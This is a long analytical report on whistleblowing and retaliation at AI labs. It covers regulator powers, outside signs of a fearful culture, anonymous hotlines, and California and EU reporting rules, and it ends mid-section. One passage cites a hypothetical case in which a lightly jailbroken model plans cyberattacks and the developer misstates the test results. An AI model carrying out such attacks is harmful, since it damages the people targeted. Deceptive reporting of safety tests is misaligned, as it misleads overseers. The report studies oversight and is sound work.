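The larger failure was late detection. In 2020, based on Boeing's documents, the FAA accepted the company's safety management system, its company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks, for the airliner business. Four years later, the panel reported that many employees did not demonstrate knowledge of the system's purpose or procedures.

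Boeing responded that it had taken important steps towards a culture in which employees speak up but had more work to do, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. The panel had made 53 recommendations, including investigations independent enough that staff would trust them not to lead to retaliation. In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 and said it was tracking their completion, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Completing a recommendation doesn't show that employees are less afraid, which someone could find out only by repeating the interviews with comparable questions.

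### Which of these powers exist over AI labs

The table compares the sources of evidence in the two cases with what is available at AI labs.

| Source of evidence | Watts Bar | Boeing | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders on site | NRC resident inspectors | FAA teams overseeing Boeing staff who do FAA work | Assessors such as METR, if the lab agrees |
| Interviews with staff | The NRC chose employees at random | A panel set up by law, with logistics arranged by Boeing | Compulsory only in a particular investigation or lawsuit |
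| Confidential outside channel | The NRC and TVA's inspector general | A joint FAA, company and union programme at some sites | Some public authorities, but no published counts for each lab |
| Comparable data over time | NRC allegation figures; repeated assessments after 2017 | Separate surveys by Boeing and unions | None public |

By law, plant owners must give NRC inspectors an office and access to the site, and inspectors may talk to workers in private. The agency can subpoena witnesses and, as a last resort, suspend a plant's licence. TVA therefore could not refuse a second round of interviews after the first letter embarrassed it.

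No government appears to have a similar standing power to send inspectors into an AI lab to ask whether staff are afraid to speak up. In the United States, developers don't need a licence to train a model, so no agency can threaten to take one away. Authorities can compel testimony in particular cases. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a labour agency can investigate a complaint of retaliation, and California may be able to question OpenAI employees in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. These inquiries usually start after something has gone wrong, as the Boeing review did. The European Union can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, but these powers don't appear to include routine interviews about the working environment.

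A confidential outside channel is the easiest of these to create without a company's consent, because an agency can accept reports and count them itself. If the agency published each lab's count every year, outsiders would have one of the two numbers in the NRC's first comparison. The other is the number of concerns raised inside the lab, which the lab would have to disclose, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

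For now, interviews like those at Watts Bar would need the lab's agreement. METR already has limited access to OpenAI and could ask to choose employees at random, meet them in groups without managers or company lawyers, and publish the share who expect retaliation. Jasmine Wang's worry that OpenAI staff will be too afraid to talk to auditors is a good reason to try this, since nearly half of the employees at Watts Bar told inspectors they thought retaliation was possible. But OpenAI could refuse, or agree once and then refuse a repeat if the results were bad.

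## Which outside signs point to retaliation, and how strongly?

Outsiders who can't question a lab's staff have to rely on signs such as resignations, lawsuits, contracts, leaks and public arguments. All of these also occur at companies that treat critics well, so a sign is useful only if it appears more often at labs where staff fear punishment than at other labs. For most signs, the difference is probably smaller than press coverage suggests.

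### Departures from safety teams

Chance quite often produces clusters in which several safety researchers quit within a few months, though outsiders often take them as a sign that something is wrong. If each member of a 40-person safety team has a 5% chance of leaving in any quarter for ordinary reasons, the team loses two people in an average quarter and has about a 5% chance of losing five or more. Five departures therefore look significant, but someone who watches ten such teams for a year has an 86% chance of seeing at least one cluster of that size.

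Departures also cluster when people hired in the same month reach their vesting dates together, or when a competitor that has just raised money wants a whole team. It helps to check where people went. If four researchers join the same competitor, a better offer is the likely reason. Someone who leaves with no job lined up, or just before her equity vests, has given up pay or equity to leave. Even that shows only that she was unhappy, not that anyone retaliated against her. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity and accused nobody of retaliation.

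Comparing departure rates within the lab is more informative. If safety researchers leave three times as often as engineers with similar seniority and pay, something about safety work is probably driving them out, but that could be a shortage of computing power rather than retaliation. If safety researchers who had objected to a decision left much more often than those who hadn't, that would point to retaliation, but outsiders rarely know who objected.

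### What leavers say and decline to say

Most farewell posts thank colleagues and say little else. The writer may have no complaints, want a good reference, or own shares she can't yet sell, whose value depends on the company's reputation. If she says she is free to criticise the company, that rules out a gag agreement but not these other reasons.

The stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic have planned could help show whether money keeps former employees quiet. Once they have sold their shares, they have much less to lose by criticizing the company. If many of them then become more critical, money probably explains some of their earlier silence. A listing will also bring news that makes everyone more talkative, so they should be compared with people who left before they had any equity.

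Vague unhappiness among former employees is weak evidence of retaliation. Accounts from several people who left at different times and describe the same manager doing the same thing are harder to explain innocently. People who leave together have usually compared notes, so their accounts are less independent than they seem.

### Lawsuits, contracts and leaks

A lawsuit is a stronger sign of retaliation than a social media post because suing costs the worker money and exposes her account to cross-examination. But a worker fired for poor performance also has a financial reason to claim retaliation. An absence of lawsuits is only weak evidence that a company doesn't retaliate, because arbitration keeps many disputes out of court and agencies often keep complaints confidential. Outsiders learn most when a case goes far enough for the company to hand over internal messages, or when claimants from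 different teams accuse the same manager.

Settlements usually end that chance. AIWI says Google tried to get rid of cases alleging wrongful termination for speaking up about research misconduct, then settled them. It doesn't name the claimants, though the description fits Satrajit Chatterjee. A company may settle because the claim is true or because a trial would cost more than the settlement.

A lawsuit can also be retaliation against someone who spoke up. In December 2021 Li Yonghe, a vice president who had resigned over Alibaba's sexual assault scandal, filed a defamation suit against the employee who had made the accusation, according to the Future of Life Institute. He denied ignoring her complaint and may have sincerely wanted to clear his name, but her former colleagues had now seen her lose her job and then face a lawsuit.

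Contract terms are an unusual sign of retaliation because an outsider who obtains a copy can read them directly. A restrictive clause may be the result of careless drafting, but a company that was only careless would delete it when someone objected. OpenAI responded to one objection with a different threat. A harmless standard contract is weaker evidence that a company doesn't retaliate, since the company can put the same restrictions into individual severance deals.

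Leaks can suggest that staff don't trust internal channels. In July 2025 someone gave Business Insider internal xAI documents and Slack messages about "Project Skippy", in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations so that Grok could learn to recognise human emotions. The consent forms gave xAI perpetual rights to the recordings. The Future of Life Institute says the insiders were worried about misuse of their likenesses. They may have been afraid to object internally, or thought publicity would work faster. It is unclear whether anyone had complained internally first.

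If a leaker can show that she reported a problem internally and got no answer, that is good evidence that the internal channel failed. If she never tried the channel, she may have been afraid or just impatient. Leaks about unreleased products are common in the technology industry and provide almost no evidence about how a lab handles safety concerns.

### Employer-review sites

Sites such as Glassdoor let people rate their employers anonymously, so junior staff can write things they would never say under their own names. But the ratings mostly reflect pay, hours and promotion, and a safety team is a small part of a large lab. A company can also easily raise its average. If it has 40 reviews averaging 3.5 stars and persuades ten contented employees to give it five stars, the average rises to 3.8.

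The text of the reviews is more useful than the average rating. If several reviews posted months apart describe the same kind of incident, they are worth following up. A burst of similar praise in the week after a scandal is suspicious, although loyal employees sometimes post praise without being asked.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company that treats outside critics harshly may treat critics on its own staff the same way. The best-documented example of harshness toward outsiders comes from OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to become a for-profit company. In 2025 OpenAI used that case to subpoena documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, cites an NBC News count of at least seven such nonprofits.

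One of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed in its court case with Musk was Encode, an advocacy group with three full-time staff. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had campaigned for SB 53, which became California's newer statute for AI developers. A sheriff's deputy served the subpoena on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home while legislators were debating the bill. Calvin says that OpenAI used the case as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and that Encode had never spoken to Musk or taken his money.

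Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing the nine requests, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces. Some, such as the request for documents about donations from Musk, closely match the company's explanation. Others go well beyond it. OpenAI asked for the identity of all Encode's funders, and all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

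Kwon said that Encode had joined the case on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said that subpoenas are routine for anyone who joins a lawsuit, and that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said the law firm had used its standard vendor, which had phoned Calvin in advance, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary as saying the main aim was transparency about who funded the groups and whether those funders held stakes in competitors.

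This explanation is plausible for part of the Encode subpoena. Musk owned a competitor, Encode had chosen to enter the case, and OpenAI later won at trial, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports. It is less convincing for the subpoena to Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who says neither he nor his organisation took part in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI asked him for every document about its governance and restructuring. Kwon replied that the Midas Project had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Johnston says insurers later refused to cover his organisation because of publicity about the subpoena.

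The subpoenas could also have affected OpenAI's staff. None of the nine requests to Encode mentions former employees, but the ones about SB 53 and OpenAI's governance would have covered their messages to Encode on those subjects. If a researcher had quietly advised Encode on the bill's whistleblower protections and Encode had complied, OpenAI would have received her texts. Whatever OpenAI intended, insiders who read about the subpoenas had a new reason not to talk to nonprofits.

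OpenAI's conduct after the subpoenas would help to distinguish a legal defence from intimidation. Calvin says he refused to hand over his private communications and OpenAI never replied to his objection. A company that badly needed the documents would probably have asked the court to enforce the request. But lawyers often make broad requests and drop whatever isn't worth a fight. Calvin also says a magistrate judge criticised OpenAI's broader conduct in gathering evidence for the case, which suggests overreach but doesn't show a motive.

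Even on the worst interpretation, the subpoenas were a decision by lawyers and policy staff about opponents outside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, suspected that almost nobody working there knew about the decision. The subpoenas are therefore weak evidence about how research managers treat their own teams.

### Named criticism by current staff

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, knew about the subpoenas by the time Calvin went public, and he objected under his own name. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes his post, in which he agreed that Musk was out to get the company but warned it against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He also wrote that speaking up was "possibly a risk to my whole career".

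Achiam thought his post might end his career, which points to retaliation, but he still felt able to publish it. His willingness to publish probably matters more, since people who are really frightened seldom say so under their own names. But Achiam held a senior position, and a company may tolerate a few prominent critics partly because they make it look open. Criticism from junior staff is better evidence that a company tolerates dissent, especially if the critics still have their projects and responsibilities a year later.

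It also matters whether staff are criticising something their leaders want. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans, and Wiblin has urged the company's employees to object to it. A few named objections from junior researchers would be better evidence of whether Anthropic retaliates than hundreds of signatures on a letter that its chief executive had also signed.

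### Why a quiet hotline can be a bad sign

The number of concerns that a lab's staff raise in a year depends on both how many problems they notice and how many of those they report, so a lower published number isn't necessarily better.

| | Concerns staff have | Share they report | Reports | Concerns nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 40 | 90% | 36 | 4 |
| Lab B | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

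Lab B looks quieter, but it has more than twice as many problems, and its managers never hear about 80 of them. A confidential survey on whether staff had reported the last problem they noticed would reveal the difference. If the answers suggested a reporting rate of 20%, an outsider could divide Lab B's 20 reports by 0.2 and estimate that it had about 100 concerns.

A high number of reports isn't always a good sign either. A third lab with 200 concerns, half of them reported, would publish a figure of 100 and look the healthiest of the three to anyone who assumes more reports are better.

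Still, Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) suggests that more internal reports are usually a good sign. The study, which AIWI cites, covered nearly two million reports at over 1,000 firms and linked higher counts to fewer fines and lawsuits. The data came from NAVEX, a hotline vendor that also handles Anthropic's anonymous reports.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 firms. The two researchers measured how actively each firm used its system with three indicators, including the number of reports. The table shows the outcomes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in activity, roughly the difference between an average firm and one more active than five firms in six.

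| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives 3.8% and 9.1% for the first year, presumably from another draft. Either way, the effect on lawsuits is small. A firm that would otherwise have 100 pending lawsuits would have about 96. An outsider could therefore infer little about one lab's legal troubles from its busy hotline, and even less about retaliation, which none of these figures measures.

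The study also can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. The more active firms were more profitable, and firms with weak governance were less likely to be active. Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* points out that richer firms have more to spend on good governance, which could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Attentive managers could also explain some of the effect, because the measures of activity include how often managers review reports.

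However, serious misconduct should cause both more internal reports and more lawsuits, so the two would rise together if the number of reports mainly reflected misconduct. Stubben and Welch found that more reports went with fewer lawsuits, which makes it more plausible that the number partly reflects how willing staff are to speak.

They found no link between the use of internal systems and reports to outside regulators. This finding doesn't support the idea that frightened staff take their reports outside, so that leaks rise as internal reports fall. Leaks to journalists could follow a different pattern, since they carry different risks.

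The data also provide a rough benchmark for anonymity. In *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Harvard Business Review, 2020), Welch and Stubben say that 71.5% of reporters disclosed their identity. If a lab's published figures showed that only 30% of its reporters had done so, it would be reasonable to suspect fear, though a new hotline that advertises its anonymity could also explain the low share.

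### Combining the signs

An observer can combine signs that point in different directions by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For each sign, the observer multiplies her odds that the lab has a culture of retaliation by a ratio, which is how likely the sign is at a lab with such a culture divided by how likely it is at a lab without one.

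The numbers in this example are invented. An observer starts with a 20% probability that a lab has a culture of retaliation, which is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. She sees one sign that is three times as likely in a lab with such a culture as in one without it. She then sees open criticism from current staff under their own names, which is half as likely in a lab with such a culture.

| Evidence | Multiply by | Odds | Probability |
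|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| A sign three times as likely under a culture of retaliation | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Named criticism by current staff | 0.5 | 0.375 | 27% |

The final figure depends heavily on the ratios. If the first sign is only 1.5 times as likely, she ends at 16%, below where she started, and if it is six times as likely, she ends at 43%. Because nobody has measured these ratios for AI labs, the calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for producing a number to quote.

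Counting several reports of one event as separate signs can mislead an observer. Suppose the first sign is a disputed dismissal and five newspapers report it. If the observer multiplied her odds by three for each article, they would rise to about 61 to 1, and she would be 98% sure. But all five articles report the same dismissal, so she should multiply only once, which leaves her at 43%.

Real consequences of the dismissal raise a subtler version of the same problem. Colleagues may resign in protest, former staff may post angry reviews and lawmakers may write to the chief executive. These are separate events, but most of them could also follow a fair dismissal. For each one, the observer should ask how much more likely a culture of retaliation makes it, given that the dismissal has already happened. Resignations might be three times as likely under such a culture overall, but only 1.2 times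 as likely after a dismissal. They would then raise her estimate that the culture exists from 43% to 47%, whereas counting them as an independent sign would raise it to 69%.

### What distorts the record

Famous cases influence judgements about retaliation more than they should. Journalists follow OpenAI very closely, so a dispute there is more likely to become public than a similar one at a small lab. The number of known disputes at a lab therefore partly reflects how much press attention it gets. Famous cases also teach outsiders to look for dismissals and lawsuits, so they may overlook retaliation against a researcher who loses her project but isn't fired.

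Open companies can also look worse because their employees are less afraid to make disputes public. Suppose a culture of retaliation makes disputes three times as common, but fear makes each one a third as likely to become public. Public disputes would then be about equally common at labs with and without that culture, so seeing one wouldn't be evidence either way. If fear made each dispute only a tenth as likely to become public, seeing one would be mildly reassuring.

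Confidentiality hides evidence on both sides, as it did after OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, so silence from either side is only weak evidence of wrongdoing. An offer by one side to waive confidentiality tells us more if the other side refuses. A worker who invites her former employer to publish its reasons for dismissing her takes a risk, but a smaller one if she is confident that its lawyers will never agree.

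Companies can also manipulate any measure that outsiders start to use. Welch and Stubben say that executives who dislike high report counts have changed the hotline's phone number, ignored reports or retaliated against the people who made them. A lab that knew outsiders approved of high counts could inflate its own by encouraging trivial reports, such as one about a broken thermostat, the article's example of a minor first-hand report.

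Trivial reports would also make other outcome statistics that AIWI wants companies to publish look better, such as the share of people who left after making a report. Suppose ten people at a lab raise safety concerns and four of them leave within a year, a rate of 40%. If 90 others report minor problems and nine of them leave, the combined rate is only 13%. Labs therefore need to publish their figures for safety concerns separately.

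Even an honest reporting system can mislead. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) warns that a reporting system can create a false impression of compliance where misconduct is common. The paper uses laboratory experiments because these systems are hard to study in real companies.

The signs below are ranked from most to least informative. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody has tested these signs against labs whose real culture is known.

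| Sign | Information about retaliation | How easily a company could fake or hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal messages released in a lawsuit | High | Hard to fake; a settlement can keep them secret |
| Matching, specific accounts from people who left at different times | High | Hard to fake; severance terms can prevent them |
| Contract terms that punish criticism | Fairly high, mostly about intent to silence | Hard to deny once public; easy to move into individual deals |
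| Junior staff openly criticising their own lab's decisions | Fairly high, as evidence against retaliation | Hard to fake in large numbers |
| Report counts published with outcomes for safety concerns | Moderate; low for counts alone | Easy without an outside audit |
| Lawsuits and agency complaints | Moderate at first, higher as evidence emerges | Hard to prevent; arbitration and settlements hide many |
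| Clustered departures from safety teams | Low to moderate | Hard to hide; easy to explain away |
| Leaks to journalists | Low, unless the leaker first tried internal channels | Hard to fake; surveillance can deter them |
| Harsh treatment of outside critics | Low for the treatment of staff | Hard to hide, because the critics can talk |
| Ratings on employer-review sites | Very low | Very easy |

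## Can anonymous reporting channels protect staff in an AI lab?

An anonymous channel can hide an employee's name, but her managers may still work out who she is from what she reports. Such a channel protects people best when many colleagues know the same facts, but at an AI lab only a handful of people may know about a dangerous test result.

### Confidential, anonymous and "verifiably anonymous"

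The recipient of a confidential report knows the reporter's name and promises to limit who else learns it, while the recipient of an anonymous report doesn't know the name. A reporter can start anonymously and identify herself later, but she can't become anonymous after giving her name.

An employee who uses an anonymous channel still has to trust whoever runs it, since a web form can record the network address of anyone who uses it. The Right to Warn letter, quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, therefore asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process. A process would meet that standard if staff could confirm that nobody can trace them, for example by reading the published findings of independent engineers who had inspected the system. OpenAI says it can't access identifying metadata, which may well be true, but staff have to take the company's word for it.

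Even a verified system protects only the route a report takes. The content can still identify its author.

### How a report gives its author away

Suppose one of the 4,500 people at a lab reports anonymously that managers cut short a safety test. If only 12 people knew about this, the reporter must be one of those 12. If two of them had already objected in a meeting, suspicion falls on those two.

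The suspicion could easily be wrong. If an objector is five times as likely to report as a colleague who said nothing, each of the two objectors has a 25% chance of being the author, and each of the other ten people has a 5% chance. A manager who punished one objector would punish the wrong person three times out of four. An anonymous channel can therefore endanger people who dissent openly, because managers may blame them for a report that someone else made.

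Access logs can narrow the search further. If 300 people had permission to open a test report but only nine had opened it before a complaint quoted it, the quotation points to those nine. The tool that OpenAI's security team reportedly used to find leakers worked this way, and it would work just as well on a hotline report.

Tighter security makes anonymous staff easier to identify, because as labs restrict access to project details to keep out spies, fewer people could have written any given report. The wide access that NDTV reported at OpenAI is bad for secrecy but helps hide who wrote a report.

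Writing style can also help identify a reporter. A colleague may recognise a favourite phrase, and software can compare the report with years of workplace messages. Finding a match is much easier among 12 suspects than among 4,500. A reporter could use a chatbot to disguise her style, but using her employer's chatbot on a work account would leave another record.

She can also leave out details that could identify her, but OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that the company might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague. A complaint general enough for any of 300 people to have written may leave investigators unsure which test to examine.

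### A company hotline

OpenAI's Integrity Line accepts written and spoken reports. The Compliance team manages it and can send the reporter questions, or invite her to a meeting, without learning who she is. The table shows what happens to a report of misconduct.

| Step | What OpenAI does | Who could learn or guess the reporter's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Compliance reads the report | Compliance staff, if the content gives her away |
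| Assignment | A team such as Compliance, Employee Relations or Security takes the lead | The investigators, and possibly the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious |
| Fact-finding | An investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved | Everyone interviewed, because the questions reveal what someone reported |
| Outcome | The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others, then reports to the appropriate manager | HR and that manager |

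Fact-finding is probably the riskiest step. An investigator can hardly ask about a shortened test without revealing that someone complained about it, though she can disguise her interest by asking about several tests at once.

Concerns about AI safety follow a different path, in which Compliance reviews them with subject experts. AIWI could not tell whether these experts come from inside or outside the company. If they are insiders, the people who know most about an unreleased model may be the reporter's teammates or the manager whose decision she is questioning.

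OpenAI's strongest written protection applies only in some EU countries. There, the company promises not to share a reporter's identity, or information that could reveal it, beyond authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. That wording covers cases where only 12 people could have made the report. Staff in San Francisco get a more general promise that OpenAI shares information on a strict need-to-know basis.

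Staff can also expose themselves before they write anything. The policy contains what appears to be an internal short link to the hotline, and an employee who follows it on a work laptop may leave a record of the visit. Opening the hotline's public address on a personal phone is safer.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 bans some kinds of retaliation and requires "large frontier developers" to offer an anonymous internal reporting process. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) says OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be in this category on 26 January, though others may have qualified without outsiders knowing.

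According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53*, covered employees can report their company if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Covered employees are those responsible for dealing with critical safety risks. If the channel were open only to them, every report would reveal that its author worked on safety. AIWI commends OpenAI for not restricting its hotline in this way. The wider access also makes safety staff who report harder to identify, because a report could have come from colleagues in other roles.

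Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes two duties that make reports harder to suppress. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must also give a quarterly summary of reports and responses to its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

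To update someone who reported anonymously, a company needs something like a mailbox that she can open without identifying herself. Each time she checks it, she could leave a trace of who she is, but the updates also let her see whether anyone is acting on her report.

The quarterly summary could matter more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report, says the two employees emailed their warnings to top executives. An email normally carries its sender's name, and the recipient can decide not to pass it on. If the two had used California's process and their concern had qualified, the directors should have seen at least a summary within about three months.

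However, a summary can expose the reporter. If it covers only one report in a quarter, an officer who knows the team may recognise who wrote it. A company could reduce this risk by leaving out dates and project names, but the directors would then find it harder to judge the danger.

OpenAI's policy doesn't promise these summaries, according to AIWI, though the company may produce them anyway.

### The board and internal audit

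Some companies let staff report directly to the board. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a questionnaire for AI developers, lists a board member or committee as a possible recipient of reports, along with an ombudsperson, a compliance officer and an independent third party.

A channel that goes directly to the board avoids the reporter's managers at first. But a company lawyer or secretary may open the board's mail, and the chief executive may be a director. Most directors also can't judge a technical warning about a model, so they will ask someone who can, and that person may know the reporter.

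Under OpenAI's policy, staff have no direct route to the board. Compliance decides which safety concerns go to the board, so it is the first to see anything that identifies the reporter. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he got an official warning for sending the board his security memo, which he had not sent anonymously.

Internal audit, the department that checks whether a company follows its own rules, can better hide who complained. An auditor who hears about one shortened test can review every test from that quarter without revealing to the team that anyone complained. This works only if such reviews are routine, because the team would suspect a complaint if an unexpected audit came a week after an argument.

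### The EU AI Office's tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025. The tool is open to employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of the companies the office oversees. They can submit documents in any official EU language and answer questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

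AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says three dedicated staff members receive all reports. They need the reporter's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. AIWI gave limited advice on the design and approves of it, but says it can't verify how well the protections work in practice.

The office has also set itself deadlines, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). It confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether the case falls within its powers. It reports back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

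The reporter is in more danger once the office contacts the lab. If officials request one particular test file, managers can guess what the reporter told the office and, if only 12 people knew it, start looking for the reporter among them. A request for all the safety tests on a model would reveal much less.

Another EU institution, the European Central Bank, lowers the risk that someone will accidentally reveal an informant's name by separating the people who receive reports from those who investigate them. According to the ECB's *BRM privacy statement*, its whistleblowing unit forwards relevant reports to the banking supervisors with a note that normally leaves out the informant's personal data.

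A reporter must also choose the right form. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) explains that the AI Office's two other complaint routes require names. One is for companies that build products on someone else's model. The office keeps those files for ten years after it closes the case, and the company complained about can access them to defend itself. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* warns that the general form isn't anonymous and directs eligible insiders to the whistleblower tool.

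Confidentiality was the main protection for most people who made reports until 2 August 2026, when the EU's whistleblower directive began to cover reports about breaches of the AI Act. It still is for many staff at American labs. They can use the tool from California, but AIWI says the EU's rules against retaliation protect only people whose contracts fall under EU law.

The United States has no equivalent federal channel designed for AI. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says there are no clear, safe pathways for reporting AI concerns to the federal government. OpenAI does tell staff in its policy that they can take catastrophic safety issues to the California attorney general's hotline.

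### A lawyer or an independent body

A reporter's own lawyer usually knows her name but has a professional duty to keep it secret, and can pass a concern to a regulator or to the company without naming her. The company's lawyers owe her no such duty. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out the company claiming attorney-client privilege over its internal discussions of a report, so she might never see those discussions if she later sued for retaliation.

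An independent body can help someone who isn't sure whether she has found a problem. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders question independent experts through a secure platform. The insider stays anonymous and doesn't reveal confidential information, so the experts are unlikely to expose her, but they also can't examine confidential evidence such as test results.

Neither a lawyer nor a nonprofit can order a lab to fix anything. A nonprofit's files are easier to obtain in court than a lawyer's confidential advice, which privilege generally protects. OpenAI's subpoena to the nonprofit Encode would have covered any messages from OpenAI staff about SB 53. A nonprofit can't be forced to disclose the name of a staff member who reports a problem if it never learns that name, although her messages could still identify her.

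### Do people choose anonymity, and does anyone act?

Welch and Stubben found that 71.5% of people who reported inside companies gave their names and 28.5% stayed anonymous. At that rate, a lab with 40 reports a year would receive about 11 anonymous ones. In AIWI's collection of 22 AI and technology cases, 73% were anonymous. The two groups aren't comparable because all of AIWI's cases became public, and people who go to the press probably have more reason to hide.

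There is less evidence on what happens after someone files an anonymous report, because no lab has published how many it received or acted on. Such reports can work in other industries. PPG acted on Wallen Lawson's anonymous complaints, though he still lost his job, and the NRC confirmed the anonymous claim about the University of Missouri reactor. Two cases are too few to show how often anonymous reports succeed.

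A reporter who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in Transformer that almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before they approached the media. But people whose complaints the company resolved had little reason to call a journalist, so this doesn't show how often official channels fail overall.

### Objections to anonymous reports

Anonymous reports are harder to follow up because the investigator can't go to the person who wrote them and ask what she meant. Two-way messaging solves much of this problem, provided she checks her messages. An anonymous channel can be worth having even if a smaller share of its reports is confirmed. Suppose a lab that accepts only named reports receives 20 a year and confirms half of them. It then opens an anonymous line, receives 20 more reports and confirms 30% of those. The share it confirms falls from 50% to 40%, but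 it finds 16 problems instead of 10.

Anonymity also makes it easier to lie. OpenAI's policy doesn't protect people who knowingly make false reports, which does little to deter someone the company can't identify. But investigators should check the evidence no matter who sent it. Safety concerns are often easier to check than other complaints because someone can rerun a test or read its logs, while harassment cases more often depend on what witnesses saw. For staff in South Korea, OpenAI says it may need to confirm the identity of people who report harassment.

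A more serious worry is that a report may contain secrets. OpenAI, citing the importance of its technology to US national security, still prohibits staff from revealing trade secrets except in disclosures that the law protects. A detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon would be dangerous on a badly secured server. Trained recipients can reduce the risk by telling the person reporting early what to leave out. A company also keeps more control over its secrets if staff trust the hotline than if they give up on it and call a newspaper.

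If a manager guesses who made an anonymous report and retaliates, the anonymity makes the retaliation harder to prove. The reporter's copies of her messages would show that she wrote them, but not that her manager had guessed this.

### What outsiders can learn from a channel

Outsiders learn nothing about retaliation from the existence of a hotline alone, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any figures on the use of its hotline.

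The European Commission doesn't appear to have published any for the AI Office's tool either. AI CERTs' *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*, a blog post from a company that sells AI certifications, found none by early 2026. It reports that a similar EU tool for reporting breaches of competition rules by large online platforms received 20 reports in 2024. If that is right, the AI Office may also receive only a few reports a year, at least at first.

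Publishing figures on reports is harder when there are few of them. If a lab received three anonymous reports in a year and disclosed that one was about a biological weapons test, the 12 people who knew about the test would come under suspicion again. To avoid this, the lab could combine several years of reports or publish only broad categories. It could still say how many anonymous and how many named reports it had confirmed, and how many people in each group had complained of retaliation. Those figures would be at least as useful to an employee deciding whether to give her name as to an outsider.

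## What do laws forbid, and what do they make companies disclose?

If a manager guesses which employee made an anonymous report and punishes them, the employee has to rely on the law. In the United States, no general federal statute protects private-sector workers who report wrongdoing. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they depend on federal laws for particular industries, such as railways and food, on state laws, and on court rulings against firing people for reasons that violate public policy. Most of these protect reports of illegal acts, so they may not cover an employee who reports the release of a dangerous AI model, which is often legal.

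*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which evaluators find that a new model, with a bit of jailbreaking, will plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, publicly misstates the test results and releases the model. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a criminal law that fits, but an evaluator deciding beforehand whether to call a government agency can't count on one applying.

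### Reports about securities

The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's agreements in 2024 relied on the rule against impeding reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but it covers only reports of possible securities law violations. It probably doesn't cover a report about a dangerous model unless the report also suggests that the lab misled investors, for example by lying about a safety test.

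OpenAI and Anthropic's planned stock market listings would widen this protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A listed lab also has to tell investors much more about its business, so a tester would have more official statements to compare with what she knows. The SEC has already charged two investment advisers with exaggerating their use of AI, according to Legal 500, but a case about playing down a model's dangers would be less familiar.

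### California's SB 53

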